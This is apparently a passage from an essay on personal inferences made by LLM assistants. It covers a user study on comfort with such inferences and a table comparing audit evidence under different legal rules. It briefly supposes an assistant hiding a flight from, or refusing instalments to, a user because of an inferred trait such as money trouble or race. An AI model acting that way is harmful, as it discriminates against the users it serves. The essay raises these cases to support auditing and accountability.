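Many inferences don't bother people. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers personal information from people's past ChatGPT conversations. Eighteen regular users tried it on their own histories and gave 215 ratings in total. Each user rated about a dozen inferences, half of which they had picked themselves and half of which the tool had picked as especially sensitive.

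Participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.8 for those they found neither.

Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to have. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to store anything about family. Others objected to errors, such as inferring a regular habit from a single request.

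Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. Some participants wanted to correct inferences, while others were content to leave an accurate one in place if they could limit who used it.

The participants knew a lot about AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, not from ChatGPT's user model. The participants also rated the inferences rather than the treatment that might follow. Someone may not mind an assistant inferring that she is short of money, but object strongly if it hides a flight from her for that reason. Monteiro and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about how companies should handle and share inferences than about which unequal answers users would accept.

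### What an audit result proves, and who can get it

The same audit result can be decisive under one kind of rule and nearly worthless under another.

| Result | Intent-based rule | Knowledge-based rule | Effect-based rule | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ when only the cue changes | Weak, unless the company saw the result and carried on | Strong once the company has seen it | Direct evidence | Almost anyone who can use the assistant |
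| A probe or decoder finds the trait | Almost no evidence | Shows what the company could have discovered | No evidence by itself | Anyone with access to the activations |
| Editing the trait in the activations changes the answer | Some evidence, if the law considers the model's own aims | Strong once the company has seen it | Helps to show the cause | Anyone who can edit the activations |
| Training rewarded the behaviour | Some evidence, stronger if staff knew | Suggests that the harm was foreseeable | No evidence by itself | The company that trained the model |
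| Staff discussed using the trait | Direct evidence | Direct evidence | No evidence by itself | The company, or a court that orders disclosure |

A counterfactual audit is the natural test for an effect-based rule, and it doesn't require a theory of what the model represents. It can also matter for rules on intent or knowledge, because if a company reads the result and leaves the assistant unchanged for another year, the audit report becomes evidence against the company.

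Tests of a model's internals add most when the cause of a decision is in dispute. Suppose an assistant refuses instalments to a Black customer who has also talked about budgets. A counterfactual audit can vary her name and the budget separately, but it can't show whether the model represented her race. If an auditor edits that representation and the refusal disappears, there is better evidence that race played a part, provided the edit didn't also change other traits.

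The travel company can test the assistant with its own flights and instructions, but it can see the activations only if it runs an open model rather than renting a closed one. Academics can examine the same open model, but without the company's instructions and customer data they may miss what happens in the actual service. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* shows that outsiders can sometimes infer what an assistant has retained about a user from its ordinary choices, which is as much a privacy risk as an auditing method.

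The provider of a closed model controls who can examine its internals. Anthropic could use its own decoder to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, but outside assessors would need the company's permission. Even an assessor with full access to the model would need the travel company's flight data to find out whether customers who mention night shifts are losing a direct flight to Honolulu.
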